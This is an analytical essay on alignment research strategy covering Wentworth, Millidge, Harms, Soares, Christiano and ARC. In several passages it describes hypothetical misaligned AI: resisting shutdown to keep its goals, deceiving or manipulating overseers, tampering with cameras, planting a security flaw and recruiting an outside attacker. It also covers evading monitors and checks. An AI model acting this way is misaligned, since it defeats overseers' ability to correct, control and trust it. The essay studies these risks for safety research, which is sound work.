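In a reply to Wentworth, AI researcher Beren Millidge says he thinks the most dangerous worlds are very hard to make safe. He argues that scientists have hardly ever solved a major problem without testing their ideas on the thing they were studying, because small errors pile up in a long chain of reasoning and only experiments reliably catch them. Physicists do study whether black holes destroy information without experimenting on one, but they rely on theories already tested extensively elsewhere. Millidge concludes that even if iterating through experiments is probably unsafe, attempting it still offers most of our chance of survival.

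A researcher can work for worlds where iteration fails and still use iteration. Hubinger's plan in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* includes preparing for a time when people can no longer check whether a model is aligned, so developers would need to trust the training process. He suspects their best evidence will come from first trying the process on model organisms, which are models with deliberately planted faults that developers know to look for. They could fail many times on these models before training one they can't check. This only works if the planted faults resemble the real ones closely enough.

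Wentworth agrees with part of this. He told the reader who asked about progress that one of the main approaches is to make hidden problems visible enough to iterate on. He said this is why interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, is so valuable. His argument therefore supports some experimental work, but it counts against methods that need visible faults and do nothing to reveal hidden ones.

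### Changing which world arrives

Millidge's main objection is that Wentworth treats whether iterative design will work as fixed. If researchers find safer ways to contain and test advanced models, iterative design could succeed where it would otherwise have failed. He thinks finding such methods is much easier than getting alignment right without any trial and error.

One of his examples comes from statistics. Suppose a check has a 5% chance of passing a faulty model, and a team keeps retraining until a model passes. If the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 faulty models passes. Statisticians handle this by making the standard stricter as the number of attempts grows. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of attempts. Millidge suggests that developers could similarly examine a model more closely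 the more often they have retrained it. They could also keep some tests that they never train against, and abandon the process if a model fails one of them. Both ideas directly address Wentworth's worry about hidden problems.

Millidge says nobody knows whether research can change which worlds allow safe iteration, which is his answer to the obvious objection that it can't. The usual arguments against iteration depend on a strong form of fast takeoff or of the sharp left turn. He saw no evidence for either when he wrote, though he notes that evidence might not be expected yet. He also points out that research can only be useless here if every possible way of making iteration safer would fail. He finds that very unlikely because so many have been proposed, including sealed simulations for testing and tools for detecting deception.

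His second point is weaker than it looks, because even though some method may exist that would make iteration safe, researchers still have to find it in time and developers have to use it. The chance of success also depends on why iteration would fail. For example, better tests can reveal hidden problems but would do little to slow a sudden jump in abilities.

Even so, small successes could be worth a lot. Let q be the probability that iterative design works, and use the earlier figures, so that the chance of survival is 95% if it works and 20% if it fails. The total chance of survival is

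0.95q + 0.20(1 − q)

Raising q, the chance that iteration works, by one percentage point adds 0.75 points to the overall chance of survival. At q = 80%, a researcher who instead worked on surviving without iteration would have to raise the chance of survival in worlds where iteration fails by 3.75 points to match this. At q = 10%, which is closer to Wentworth's view, she would need to raise it by only about 0.83 points. Direct work on the hard worlds therefore needs a smaller improvement to match Millidge's proposal when iteration is less likely to work.

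The value formula used earlier can include this kind of work, provided it describes each world by facts the researcher cannot change. How fast AI abilities can grow might be one such fact. Whether developers have a reliable test for deception depends partly on her work, so it counts as an effect of that work.

### Iterating towards an AI that accepts correction

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), Max Harms gave a detailed example of what such iteration might involve. Harms has proposed training an AI whose only goal is to be *corrigible*, meaning it accepts correction and helps people find and fix its faults. The hope is that a nearly corrigible AI would help people fix its remaining flaws. Wentworth had challenged this proposal, citing his own 2022 essay. Harms agrees that the plan would probably fail, and he calls trying to build a corrigible superintelligence reckless.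 He disputes only that anyone can know in advance that the plan would fail.

He imagines a model named Yunna, whose thousands of copies work together like a thousand brilliant people thinking at high speed. Yunna reasons in readable text. Specialists study its internal workings, set traps for it and keep it under strict security. Its training rewards it for shutting down when told to and for reporting any copy that suggests a scheme. A wise and cautious man is in charge. But the training examples contain mistakes, so Yunna's idea of corrigibility is slightly wrong, and it might behave very badly in unfamiliar conditions.

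Harms then applies Wentworth's list to Yunna. An idea that spreads among the copies might suddenly make them more capable, but he thinks watchful staff could notice and shut them down. Yunna might learn to write persuasively about its corrigibility, and so manipulate the staff without planning to. He worries most that nobody can say exactly what corrigibility is. If Yunna helped researchers clarify the concept, it might win them over to its own flawed version. He suggests passing its arguments through paraphrasing programs and giving the results to sceptical philosophers.

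He puts the chance of doom at 25% from sudden jumps in ability, 50% from deception and hidden problems, and 70% from confusion about the goal. The plan has to survive all three, so if they are independent its chance of success is

0.75 × 0.50 × 0.30 ≈ 11%

Harms describes these numbers as thinking out loud, and they apply to an exceptionally careful project with no race against competitors. Cutting the risk from sudden jumps by ten points would raise the chance of success to about 13%, while cutting the risk from confusion, the worst problem, by ten points would raise it to 15%. This favours Wentworth's advice if the two cuts are equally hard to make.

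Wentworth objected in the comments that training rewards only Yunna's output. It can favour text that looks like an honest search for Yunna's faults, but it cannot directly favour the search itself, which may be harder than faking one. Harms compared Yunna to a student who passes harder and harder algebra tests. The student might be cheating, but each pass is still some evidence of understanding. Wentworth replied that people who rely on such indirect evidence usually misunderstand what they are measuring, so it is "a coinflip" whether they even change their minds in the right direction.

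If Wentworth is right about that, behavioural tests on Yunna would be worthless, because they would not improve any decision. This claim is very strong, and he supports it mainly with a general impression of how other fields work. Harms thinks many fields make progress despite similar problems. Wentworth thinks they mostly avoid such problems, for example by selling to customers who can recognise a bad product, or only pretend to make progress. Experiments on model organisms could test part of his claim, since the experimenters know which models they planted the fault in and can check whether a test identifies them. Wentworth could still say that a fault nobody planted would behave differently.

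### Planning for several scenarios

In 2023, Anthropic instead described its research as a portfolio spread across optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios, because it considered all of them plausible and doubted that anyone could predict which would hold. An employee who answered questions about the plan said that views within the company averaged out to a nearly even spread across the scenarios, and that there was little evidence so far to shift it.

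The portfolio is still weighted towards the intermediate scenarios, where the company expects research to have the most impact. In the easier of these, it would keep improving existing training methods, and in the harder ones it thinks interpretability may be the most promising approach. It expects safety research to make little difference to the risk in pessimistic scenarios. The same employee said that work on relatively easy worlds was attractive because it might raise the chance of a good outcome there from, say, 20% to 30%. Wentworth advises the opposite because he expects extra work in those worlds to achieve almost nothing.

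Anthropic hopes its work on detecting dangerous behaviour will also help in the other scenarios, by showing that systems are safe or by supporting warnings of danger. It also says it should always act as if it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it has sufficient evidence that it is not.

A portfolio can spread risk only if its parts do not work against each other. One critic of the plan pointed out that building ever more capable models to study them may be fine in an optimistic scenario but very dangerous in a pessimistic one. A company that considers every scenario plausible can also defend almost any decision by naming a scenario in which it makes sense. To avoid this, the company would need to also count the harm each activity does in the other scenarios.

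Anthropic and its staff have since continued to treat the hard worlds as possible. Hubinger supports handing alignment research over to AI as soon as possible, but thinks people must also work on the hardest parts themselves, partly because they otherwise wouldn't know what to ask the automated researchers to do and might run out of time. Three days after the date of its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that some of its statements about risk covered only failures similar to those it had found in that model, "not all future alignment risks".

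### When Wentworth's conclusion holds

Let F be the worlds where iterative design fails and S the worlds where it succeeds. Let g be the amount that a year of the researcher's work would raise the chance of a good outcome in each. Wentworth's advice is right for her if

P(F) × g(F) > P(S) × g(S)

If iterative design has an 80% chance of succeeding, g(F) must be more than four times g(S). If the chance is only 10%, g(F) need only exceed a ninth of g(S). Wentworth argues that P(F) is high and g(S) is close to zero, and if he is right about both, even slight progress in the worlds where iteration fails would be enough. But he offers much less evidence about g(F), so a researcher who accepts the rest of his argument still has to name a project that would help in those worlds and estimate how much she could add to it.

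## When a researcher may assume a favourable world

A researcher with no project that would help in the hard worlds may still answer her critics by arguing that if we are in one, we are lost anyway, so she should work on the favourable ones.

Sometimes this answer is correct. Let N be the favourable assumption, for example that AI abilities will grow smoothly, and let g(A, N) be what direction A adds to the chance of a good outcome if N is true. A beats B if

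P(N) × [g(A, N) − g(B, N)] > P(not N) × [g(B, not N) − g(A, not N)]

If nothing anyone does matters when N is false, the right-hand side is zero and she can ignore the unfavourable world, however probable it is. But she usually has evidence only that A fails in that world. To conclude that "we are lost anyway", she also needs separate reasons to believe that B fails there and that A does no harm there.

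### The sharp left turn

The sharp left turn is a good test case, because many researchers' plans would fail if it happened. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects some team's AI to become good at fields far outside its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, until it can threaten the whole world more or less alone. He thinks it wouldn't need training in each skill, just as humans reached the moon without generations of natural selection for rocket engineering.

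Soares expects the system's alignment to fail at the same moment, and he explains why with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, and so gave them hunger and sexual desire. Humans later became able to reason about reproduction, but they did not adopt it as their goal. They kept enjoying good food, and they invented condoms so that they could have sex without reproducing.

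He thinks abilities spread because the same ways of thinking accurately help with many different tasks. A system that starts to learn them tends to learn more of them. Nothing similar moves its goals towards what the developers wanted, since a system can think well in pursuit of almost any goal. Greater ability also makes trained restraints, such as accepting shutdown, harder to maintain. Most goals are easier to achieve if nobody switches the system off, so the system gains a reason to resist. None of this requires an AI that rewrites its own code, as humans outstripped the other animals without being able to redesign their brains.

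Soares says in advance that some encouraging results would not reassure him, such as language models answering moral questions as well as other questions. He admits that people who doubt his view will probably go on doubting it until it is too late, because most of the advance evidence he expects is already available. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. So could systems that passed certain levels of ability without a left turn, though he can't say which levels.

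This is consistent with the rule that expected evidence must balance, since if ordinary progress can't raise his confidence much, it shouldn't lower it much either. It also makes the dispute very hard to settle. If Soares is right, a researcher who assumes smooth progress for now and plans to change course at the first sign of trouble won't see that sign in time, so she has to decide using roughly the evidence she has today.

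### Plans that need the problem to be absent

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares reviewed the field's main proposals and concluded that most either assume the sharp left turn won't happen or focus on something else.

One of his cases is *eliciting latent knowledge*, a plan to train a second system alongside the main one to report what the main one knows, including whether it has begun to consider deceiving people. A third system uses these reports to bring out the bad behaviour, so that further training can correct it. The hope is that if training can produce a mind, similar training can produce a system that can read it.

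Soares asks what happens if the main system takes a sharp left turn partway through. Its new abilities may not have come from training, much as human technology accumulated in culture rather than in genes, and more training may not correct the system quickly enough. The reporting system may also stop understanding what it reads. He compares it to a brain-imaging project that follows mammals throughout their evolution and decodes vision quite well, until one species begins to reason about abstract mathematics and the tools are no use. If the reporting system does keep up, it must have become extremely capable itself, and the developers then need a way to keep it honest through its own left turn, which is the problem they started with.

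The plan could still work if systems gained most of their abilities slowly, through training. Soares thinks the plan takes this for granted, and that the assumption removes the hard part of the problem.

He is much more positive about interpretability. He thinks it would solve the hard problem only if the tools still worked on difficult concepts after a left turn, the system happened to be built so that people could aim it at a chosen concept, and the tools gave people a deep enough understanding to do so. He doubts all three, but he still wants more people to work on interpretability because better tools would improve everyone's position and strengthen whatever other plan turned up.

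Soares therefore objects to plans that could succeed completely and still leave the hard problem untouched, not to plans with a low chance of success. He praises John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, the idea that different minds tend to form the same concepts because the structure of the world makes those concepts useful. Soares doubts the idea, but the work would help with the hard problem if it succeeded. He is also glad that some people openly try to find a way around the problem.

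Soares warns that he imagined nearly all the dialogues in the essay, though an exchange with Stuart Armstrong and his colleagues uses real quotations. He expected that he had misunderstood some proposals in important ways, and he did not check most of them with the people he named. So the essay is good evidence of how these plans look to someone who expects a sharp left turn, but weaker evidence that their supporters never thought about one.

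### Unlikely is different from hopeless

Some people have considered a sharp left turn and judge it unlikely. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the evolutionary analogy that Soares relies on. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but almost all of that learning is lost when a generation dies, and only a slight change in the genes remains. Pope argues that humans leapt ahead because they began to pass on what they had learned, so knowledge could build up far faster than it could through evolution. AI developers do not throw away what their systems learn in the same way, so Pope sees no comparable loss to eliminate and no reason to expect a comparable leap.

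*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this goes too far. Even if Pope has fully explained one development in human history, it does not follow that forecasters should never cite evolution. That standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, since the mechanism is rarely the same in the new case. Pope's conclusion is also narrower than it may sound, since he said in discussion that sudden jumps from other sources, such as better algorithms or systems that learn on their own, were more likely than one like the human leap. A researcher who finds him persuasive should lower her probability of a sharp left turn, perhaps by a lot, but not to zero.

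She would then be saying that the bad world is unlikely, which is different from saying that it is hopeless. A critic can answer the first claim with evidence that the bad world is more probable than she thinks, and the second by naming a project that would help there. She should decide which claim she is relying on, because it is easy to switch between them whenever someone challenges one and never defend either.

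### Comfortable improbabilities

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, attacked the whole habit in "Death with Dignity", an essay he published on April Fool's Day 2022. He thought humanity's chance of survival was close to zero. He still wanted people to work on it, but without pretending that the odds were better, and he proposed that they count progress in log-odds. If p is the probability of survival, then

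log-odds = log₂(p / (1 − p))

Yudkowsky's "dignity" is the log odds of survival, measured in bits. Each additional bit doubles the odds, which raises a 50% chance of survival to 67% but a 0.1% chance only to 0.2%. The second gain feels like nothing, but a researcher who counts in bits can see both as equal progress.

Counting bits instead of probability also weakens the case for working on favourable worlds. Suppose a researcher gives 90% probability to a grim world, where the chance of survival is 0.1%, and 10% to a favourable one, where it is 50%. Suppose she can add one bit in either world but not both. Helping in the grim world would raise the overall chance of survival by about 0.09 percentage points, while helping in the favourable one would raise it by 1.67, almost 19 times as much. If she counts expected bits instead, helping in the grim world is worth nine times as much as helping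 in the favourable one.

The 1.67 points are real, however, and survival depends on probability rather than bits. Maximising expected log-odds as a final goal would also lead to strange choices. Suppose a researcher with that goal is offered a free study that will show the chance of survival to be either 0.1% or 1%, with equal probability. Her present estimate is 0.55%, or about −7.5 bits, but she expects an average of about −8.3 bits after the study. She would therefore refuse to read it unless the result would help her act much better. By Good's theorem, someone who maximises the chance of survival would have no reason to refuse. Yudkowsky agreed in discussion that probability is what counts in the long run. He meant log-odds as a guide for the short run, when the chances are poor and many small improvements have to build on each other.

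So the choice of scale doesn't defeat the argument for working in favourable worlds. Yudkowsky's other objections are about what people do with the argument. He thinks that if humanity survives, it will be because something went unexpectedly well and people who had kept facing the facts were able to use it. Someone who has planned around one particular piece of luck is badly placed to use any other. He also thinks that people who answer objections with "otherwise we are doomed anyway" tend to produce harmful schemes that draw effort away from better work. Finally, he says that in such a treacherous field, a plan that looks 40% likely to work has no chance. He gives no data for this, and it is surely too strong as a general rule.

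His best objection is that people keep making such assumptions. When they meet another unpleasant fact, they decide that it too would be fatal and assume it away, usually without keeping count. He says that even if it were ever justified to stake everything on an improbable assumption, a person could do it only once.

The arithmetic is on his side. Suppose a plan needs five independent assumptions and each has a 70% chance of being true. The chance that all five are true is

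0.7⁵ ≈ 17%

With just two assumptions, the probability that all of them hold is 49%, so the researcher is planning for a world that is slightly less likely than not. A plan that would add 2 points if all five assumptions held is worth about 0.34 points in expectation. A rival plan that needed only one of them would be worth as much if it added 0.48 points when that assumption held.

Real assumptions are rarely independent. If five assumptions, each 70% likely, were always either all true or all false, the chance that all five held would be 70%. If they tended to exclude one another, they might never all be true at once. A researcher can allow for this by estimating how likely each assumption is given that the earlier ones hold, and multiplying those probabilities instead.

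### Playing to one's outs

People who are almost certain to lose sometimes have to plan around unlikely events. Jeffrey Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* illustrates this with the card game Magic: The Gathering, where an *out* is a draw that would still let a losing player win. Suppose a player will lose next turn unless she draws one of two cards from the forty left in her deck. Her chance is only 5%, but she should play as if she will draw one of them, because moves that only make her defeat less lopsided are wasted.

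Ladish thinks this is the same strategy as Yudkowsky's under a name he finds less depressing. He also says that it doesn't justify betting on a clever scheme one doesn't believe in, and that someone who knows of no outs should look for some. He distinguishes unlikely things that are comfortable to assume from "things that have to work in order to avoid extinction", and thinks researchers can legitimately work on one necessary part of a plan even if the other parts will probably fail.

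If every route to survival needs the same five things to go right, each with a 70% chance, a researcher who raises one of them to 80% adds 2.4 percentage points to the chance of survival. The other four assumptions reduce the value of all her options by the same proportion, so they don't affect which option is best. An assumption that only her own plan needs can change which option is best, because it lowers the value of only that plan.

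Readers of Ladish's essay objected that a Magic player knows what is in her deck, but nobody knows all of humanity's outs. The outs a researcher can think of may not be real, and they may be a small share of those that exist. If she treats them as the full list, she may accept a risky plan because nothing else seems to work, and ruin chances she never noticed. One reader added that if the out is simply "things turn out less bad than I expect", ordinary good play will usually beat any elaborate plan. Ladish agreed that finding outs is very hard and said he knew of none, but he was working on things an out might need.

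Raymond Arnold, who runs workshops on planning, has watched people make this mistake on a small scale. He gave three fairly junior alignment researchers levels of *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game that people normally solve by trying things out. Before moving anything, they had to write a complete plan and put a probability on each step. Each of them decided that the level was impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, and then gave that assumption about a 70% chance. When the plan failed, they picked a new doubtful assumption, said 70% again, and failed again. All nine predictions were wrong, and the only sign of learning was that one person eventually went down to 60%. If the probabilities had been accurate and the predictions independent, nine failures in a row would happen a few times in 100,000.

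A later group, which included more experienced people, did better. One person solved the level on the first attempt, and another failed but had given a suitably low probability of success. A third gave a probability of about 50% on each of three attempts and was still surprised by every error.

The result is weak evidence because it comes from a handful of people playing a game. Arnold had no comparison group and doesn't know whether the first three had ever practised estimating probabilities. The designers also meant the puzzles to mislead, though in most ways the puzzles are easier and clearer than research. Every level has a solution, so "this is impossible unless X" is some evidence for X. The players overrated that evidence because they had not thought of all the other possibilities. Alignment researchers have no guarantee of a solution, so the same inference is weaker for them, which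 makes the result more worrying for alignment.

### A test for assuming a favourable world

A researcher can reasonably work on a favourable assumption if she meets four conditions. First, she states the assumption. Second, she keeps track of how likely it is to be true and, if she makes several assumptions, how likely they are to all be true. Third, her work does no harm if the assumption is false. Fourth, no other direction open to her does better when she considers both favourable and unfavourable worlds.

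The last condition is the inequality at the start of this section, and it already covers the third condition if the researcher counts harm properly. The third is still worth checking separately, because she would stop looking for harm if she thought "we are lost anyway".

This example compares three projects, assuming a 30% chance of a sharp left turn. The figures are invented and show how many percentage points each project adds to the chance of a good outcome.

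| | No sharp left turn (70%) | Sharp left turn (30%) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates | 1.2 | −1 | 0.54 |
| Interpretability | 1 | 0.2 | 0.76 |
| Theory of how to aim advanced AI | 0 | 1.5 | 0.45 |

The interpretability researcher passes. She says openly that her tools will probably stop working well if abilities jump, which she gives a 30% chance. Her work still helps a little in that case, as Soares grants. He also suspects that interpretability will speed up AI abilities before it is good enough to help with the hard problem, so the 0.2 has to be what remains after subtracting that harm. Neither of the other projects scores higher. She needs to keep watching the probability, because if the chance of a sharp left turn rises above about 43%, the theory project will score higher than hers.

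The project on safety certificates fails. It resembles Soares's story about an invented company, OpenMind, whose staff train a system to accept shutdown in games and to answer moral questions correctly, and conclude that alignment was easy. Suppose a researcher issues certificates based on results like these, and her company relies on them when it decides whether to build a much more capable system. If she ignores the sharp left turn, her project scores highest of the three, with 1.2 points against 1 for interpretability. If she counts it, her project falls behind, because in that world her certificates persuade people to go ahead when they might have stopped. On these figures, she can't defend the project by saying that everyone is lost in that world anyway, because the theory project would have helped there.

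She might be able to rescue the project if every certificate stated clearly that it did not apply to systems with much broader abilities. If the company acted on that warning, the harm would disappear and her score would rise to 0.84, slightly ahead of interpretability. The warning would have to prevent about three-quarters of the harm just to match interpretability's score, and whether it does depends on people under pressure to release a product.

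Stating the assumption may be the hardest condition to meet, because people often don't know what they are assuming. A technique that Scott Alexander described in 2009 can help. His example was a doctor who could save ten patients by killing a healthy traveller for his organs. People tend to object that the organs wouldn't match, which is medically sensible but lets them avoid the moral question. Alexander then asks what they would do in the *least convenient possible world*, where the organs match perfectly. LessWrong's *Least convenient possible world* defines the principle as assuming, when disputing a general argument, that all the specific details favour that argument. If the resulting world is all but impossible, one should accept that the argument is valid and dispute whether it applies to the real world.

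For the certificate researcher, the least convenient world is one where abilities jump, her tests miss the danger, the company trusts them, and some other project would have helped. If she would work on the other project in that world, her present choice depends on that world being improbable, and she can consider how improbable it is. If she would still issue certificates, she has another reason for issuing them and ought to find out what it is. She can also put the convenient details back one at a time to see which of them changes her answer. Readers of Alexander's essay worried that too much of this trains people to stop looking for practical ways out, which research may need. In her case, one might be to print a warning on the certificate, and she can ask the company whether it would heed one.

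## Whether one failure story is enough to drop an approach

The certificate researcher imagined the least convenient world to check her own reasons. Paul Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021) describes a way of doing alignment research that consists almost entirely of checks like this. He proposes a training algorithm and then looks for a *failure story*, a concrete account of how the algorithm, applied as intended, could still produce an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. If he finds even one plausible story, he rejects the algorithm and either changes it or looks for another. Whether one story should also make a researcher leave a whole direction is a separate question.

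### Three rounds on paper

Christiano starts with an AI that learns to predict what its cameras will show after each action it might take. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan whose video should get the best rating. In his failure story, the AI understands the world better than the raters. It finds a plan that gains influence in ways they cannot see, then tampers with the cameras so that they show something better than any real outcome. He thinks this is pretty likely to happen eventually, though far from certain, but for his purposes the story only has to be consistent with what he knows. He tests that by adding details. For example, the AI might write a security flaw into some configuration files and send an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker.

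One fix is to give the raters AI assistants that point out consequences they missed, as in *debate*, where AI systems argue with each other and a person judges. Christiano's failure story for these methods is that the AI may also learn to predict events off camera, such as what code a computer is running. The search that produced this knowledge is too complicated to divide into pieces for assistants, so they can't recover it, and the raters still miss consequences that depend on it.

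His next proposal, *imitative generalization*, searches only among models of the world that a person can understand with help. It picks one that she finds plausible and that lets her predict the same videos. Its failure story is more exotic than the last one. In it, the AI models the world atom by atom and finds an easy way to read the video data directly from the simulated atoms. Explaining how atoms make up people and computers would make the model longer without improving its predictions, so the search would leave that explanation out. The person would then have an accurate model but couldn't use it to find out whether anyone had tampered with the cameras.

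Christiano then objects that his story is impossible as first told, because no computer can run a detailed simulation of physics that includes the computer itself. A weaker version avoids this objection. The AI must think about some things in broader terms than atoms, but its terms could still be finer than human ones, or simply alien, which would cause the same difficulty. He decides that this could probably happen and goes back to improving or replacing imitative generalization.

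If all his algorithms look doomed and he has no new ideas, he looks for contradictions in the failure stories, and he may add an explicit assumption about the world that rules some of them out. If the stories still hold up, he tries to combine them into a single account of why alignment might be impossible. He counts this as a second way to succeed, because it would show where the fundamental difficulties lie.

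### Iterating without the future systems

Wentworth and Millidge disagreed about whether developers can safely iterate on advanced AI. Christiano's method lets researchers iterate on algorithms before any advanced AI exists. Thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often quicker than finding out how it behaves in practice. He can look for failures in simple or extreme cases, since the algorithm is supposed to work in those too. An algorithm that survives this search also has a good chance of working whatever future AI looks like and however fast it arrives, so its designer has to make fewer guesses about unknown facts.

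One reader objected that a researcher can reject an algorithm quickly, because a single failure story is enough, but would have to consider every plausible story before accepting an algorithm. Christiano replied that the field was a long way from any algorithm good enough to accept, so researchers had plenty of fast iteration to do first.

He guessed that there was a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story. That test depends on whether he and others can think of such a story, so a strategy could pass and still fail in use. He expected engineering to take vastly more effort than theory, even if the theory went well. He also wanted experimental work to go on alongside the theory, partly because he thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming.

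### How improbable a story may be

Rohin Shah asked Christiano how he decides that a failure story is compelling enough for him to return to looking for algorithms. Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until something proves it implausible, which he called a "pretty low bar". *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, an essay on the same method, states that any counterexample counts in worst-case reasoning, however improbable.

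Christiano calls a story plausible as long as it contradicts nothing he knows, so a plausible story may not describe a plausible world in the sense used so far. His stories are evidence that an approach could fail, but they may not make the worlds they describe any more likely. If such a world is very improbable, even a story with no flaws may barely lower the value of a research direction.

A researcher choosing between algorithms on paper can ignore how probable a failure story is without much harm, because she can return next week to an algorithm she rejected too hastily. But if she leaves a research direction too hastily, she may lose years of skill and standing. The objection that a failure story may be improbable therefore applies mostly to using failure stories to judge research directions.

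Another objection does apply to the choice of algorithms. One critic complained that researchers who use the method guard against so many speculative dangers that they end up exploring a tiny and contorted part of the possible solutions. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano pursues this work, concedes that its approach may completely miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models. Christiano defends his simple, artificial cases by saying that he knows of no alignment method that needs a model's thinking to be complicated, so a method that fails on simple thinking probably fails on messy thinking too. This seems reasonable, but a method might rely on some regular feature of real networks that neither logic nor known facts guarantee, and he would reject it before anyone had tested it.

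Christiano has mostly used failure stories to find what to repair in an approach, and he doesn't treat one as a reason to abandon it. He told Shah that he could probably always tell a failure story about iterated amplification, his own version of the assistant idea, but until mid-2017 he thought something like it might work without too many big changes. He also saw no clear distinction between changing an algorithm a lot and starting a new one.

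Christiano also supports other people's approaches that he thinks could fail. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and explains how each main kind could fail. He still calls the research great work and thinks many people should do it. In a reply to a reader, he said that technical people should by default work on reducing the risk in worlds where existing methods can work, because developers could still apply them badly.

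### Approaches that fail alone

Wentworth raised a different objection in a 2024 essay, using the example of two imagined researchers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the plan to train a second system to report what the main one knows. She correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, produces some small results and feels that he is making progress.

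One commenter thought this massively overconfident about both methods. The theoretical objections show that each could fail in the worst case, but a combination of imperfect methods might still align real systems. The commenter compared this to the travelling salesman problem, the problem of finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Computer scientists know of no fast method that solves every case, but some restricted cases are easy. The commenter also cited experimental papers by Stephen Casper and colleagues on making models more robust and by Akbir Khan and colleagues on debate, which they would not have written if they had treated the problems as unsolvable. These papers are evidence that both research directions could still produce results, but they don't show that a combination of methods would align a system much more capable than its overseers.

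The commenter would drop both directions if they were confident that the theoretical objections also ruled out patchwork solutions. That would take much more than one failure story for each method. Another reader doubted that anyone would prove such a general impossibility, because alignment's requirements are loose enough to allow many solutions. If that reader is right, the commenter would have to accept evidence weaker than proof, or nothing could persuade them to drop either direction.

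Christiano's method also applies to combinations of algorithms, because a combination is itself an algorithm. A researcher can propose using debate together with a latent-knowledge reporter, then look for one story in which both fail. So the objection doesn't undermine his way of choosing algorithms, but it does show that a direction isn't necessarily worthless just because its method fails when used by itself.

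Combining approaches helps less when they fail together. Suppose, with invented figures, that two checks each miss 30% of dangerous plans. If their misses are independent, 9% of dangerous plans get past both. If they miss exactly the same plans, 30% still get through and the second check adds nothing. The risk is higher still if the AI can search for plans that get past both, because it needs to find only one.

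Christiano suspects that much of the field's work shares causes of failure. Attempts to shape what a model learns could all fail if very capable models reliably learn to do whatever training rewards, however developers set up the details. Attempts to monitor and contain models could all fail once people can't recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out. Soares's sharp left turn would be another shared cause. A failure story is therefore much stronger evidence against an approach if the same cause would also disable the methods that might have made up for its weakness. Christiano's story about off-camera events gains some strength this way, since it applies to debate, amplification and related methods at once.

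### Mistakes worth making

An approach can also be valuable for what its failure teaches. In *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, an essay for the AI safety company Conjecture, Adam Shimi (2022) wrote that he wouldn't bet on any current alignment proposal but wanted more work on many of them. He took his title from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who said that his friend Yutaka Taniyama had a gift for making mistakes in the right direction. The conjecture they developed together later led to a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

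Shimi's other examples include Copernicus, whose astronomy at first predicted observations less accurately than Ptolemy's, and complexity theory, which has progressed more by studying why some problems are hard than by waiting for clean solutions. He disagrees with how ARC states the latent-knowledge problem and with every solution it proposed, but he values the work because it pushed people to solve the problem or explain exactly why they couldn't.

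These examples can't show how often a mistaken idea turns out to be useful, because historians remember the mistakes that led somewhere. Shimi admits that most strange new ideas will be garbage. When he wrote, he also thought researchers might have only 5 to 15 years, far less than the history of astronomy suggests they need. A researcher who relies on his argument should be able to name something she or her colleagues would learn if her approach failed.

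Christiano would agree with most of Shimi's argument. When he needs a new algorithm, he looks at how the old ones failed and tries to design one that avoids those failures. The argument therefore supports this method of choosing algorithms. It counts only against abandoning a direction at the first failure story, before learning from the failure.

### What ARC has reported since

ARC's record shows what happened to one programme whose researchers knew of serious objections and continued. An earlier post, ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, set out a plan for the latent-knowledge problem in three steps:

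1. Define formally what counts as an explanation of a network's behaviour.
2. Find specific enough explanations for the behaviours that matter.
3. Check whether a particular instance of a behaviour happened for the reason in the explanation.

The third step would let people notice when an answer looked good for an unusual reason, such as deception. The post predicted significant progress on the first and third steps within six months, but offered no simple reason to think the second was feasible.

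ARC kept the worst-case approach. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) describes making worst-case assumptions wherever a method's success depends on unknown facts about advanced AI.

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its agenda. He worries most about facts that have no explanation inside the network. The language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in American politics, so ARC's method has to treat this as a brute fact about the training data. But if the method also treats a model's good behaviour in tests as a brute fact, it will miss a model that behaves well only to deceive. ARC had made little progress on deciding which facts the method should accept without explanation. In a post titled *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, ARC recommended his objections to its readers, and it continued the programme.

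In 2025 ARC changed its goal. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes trying to estimate what a network will do more efficiently than by running it on random inputs. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Someone relying on random trials would need about 10¹⁸ of them, but someone who knew that the network worked this way could estimate the three probabilities separately with about 3 million trials and multiply them. ARC's *matching sampling principle* is a conjecture that, for any kind of network, some estimator that reasons from the network's structure is at least as accurate as random trials that take the same computing time, provided the estimator has a short explanation of that structure.

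ARC previously had no benchmark for judging whether its methods were good enough. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one ARC researcher's personal view, reports that by 2026 ARC had an estimator that beat sampling on simple networks with random weights. Results on trained networks were much weaker. ARC did not fully understand any non-trivial case of finding the structure that training adds and giving it to an estimator, and the researcher wrote that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". ARC had mostly postponed the third step of its old plan because nobody had managed to turn it into a well-defined conjecture.

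### Accepting an approach and pursuing it

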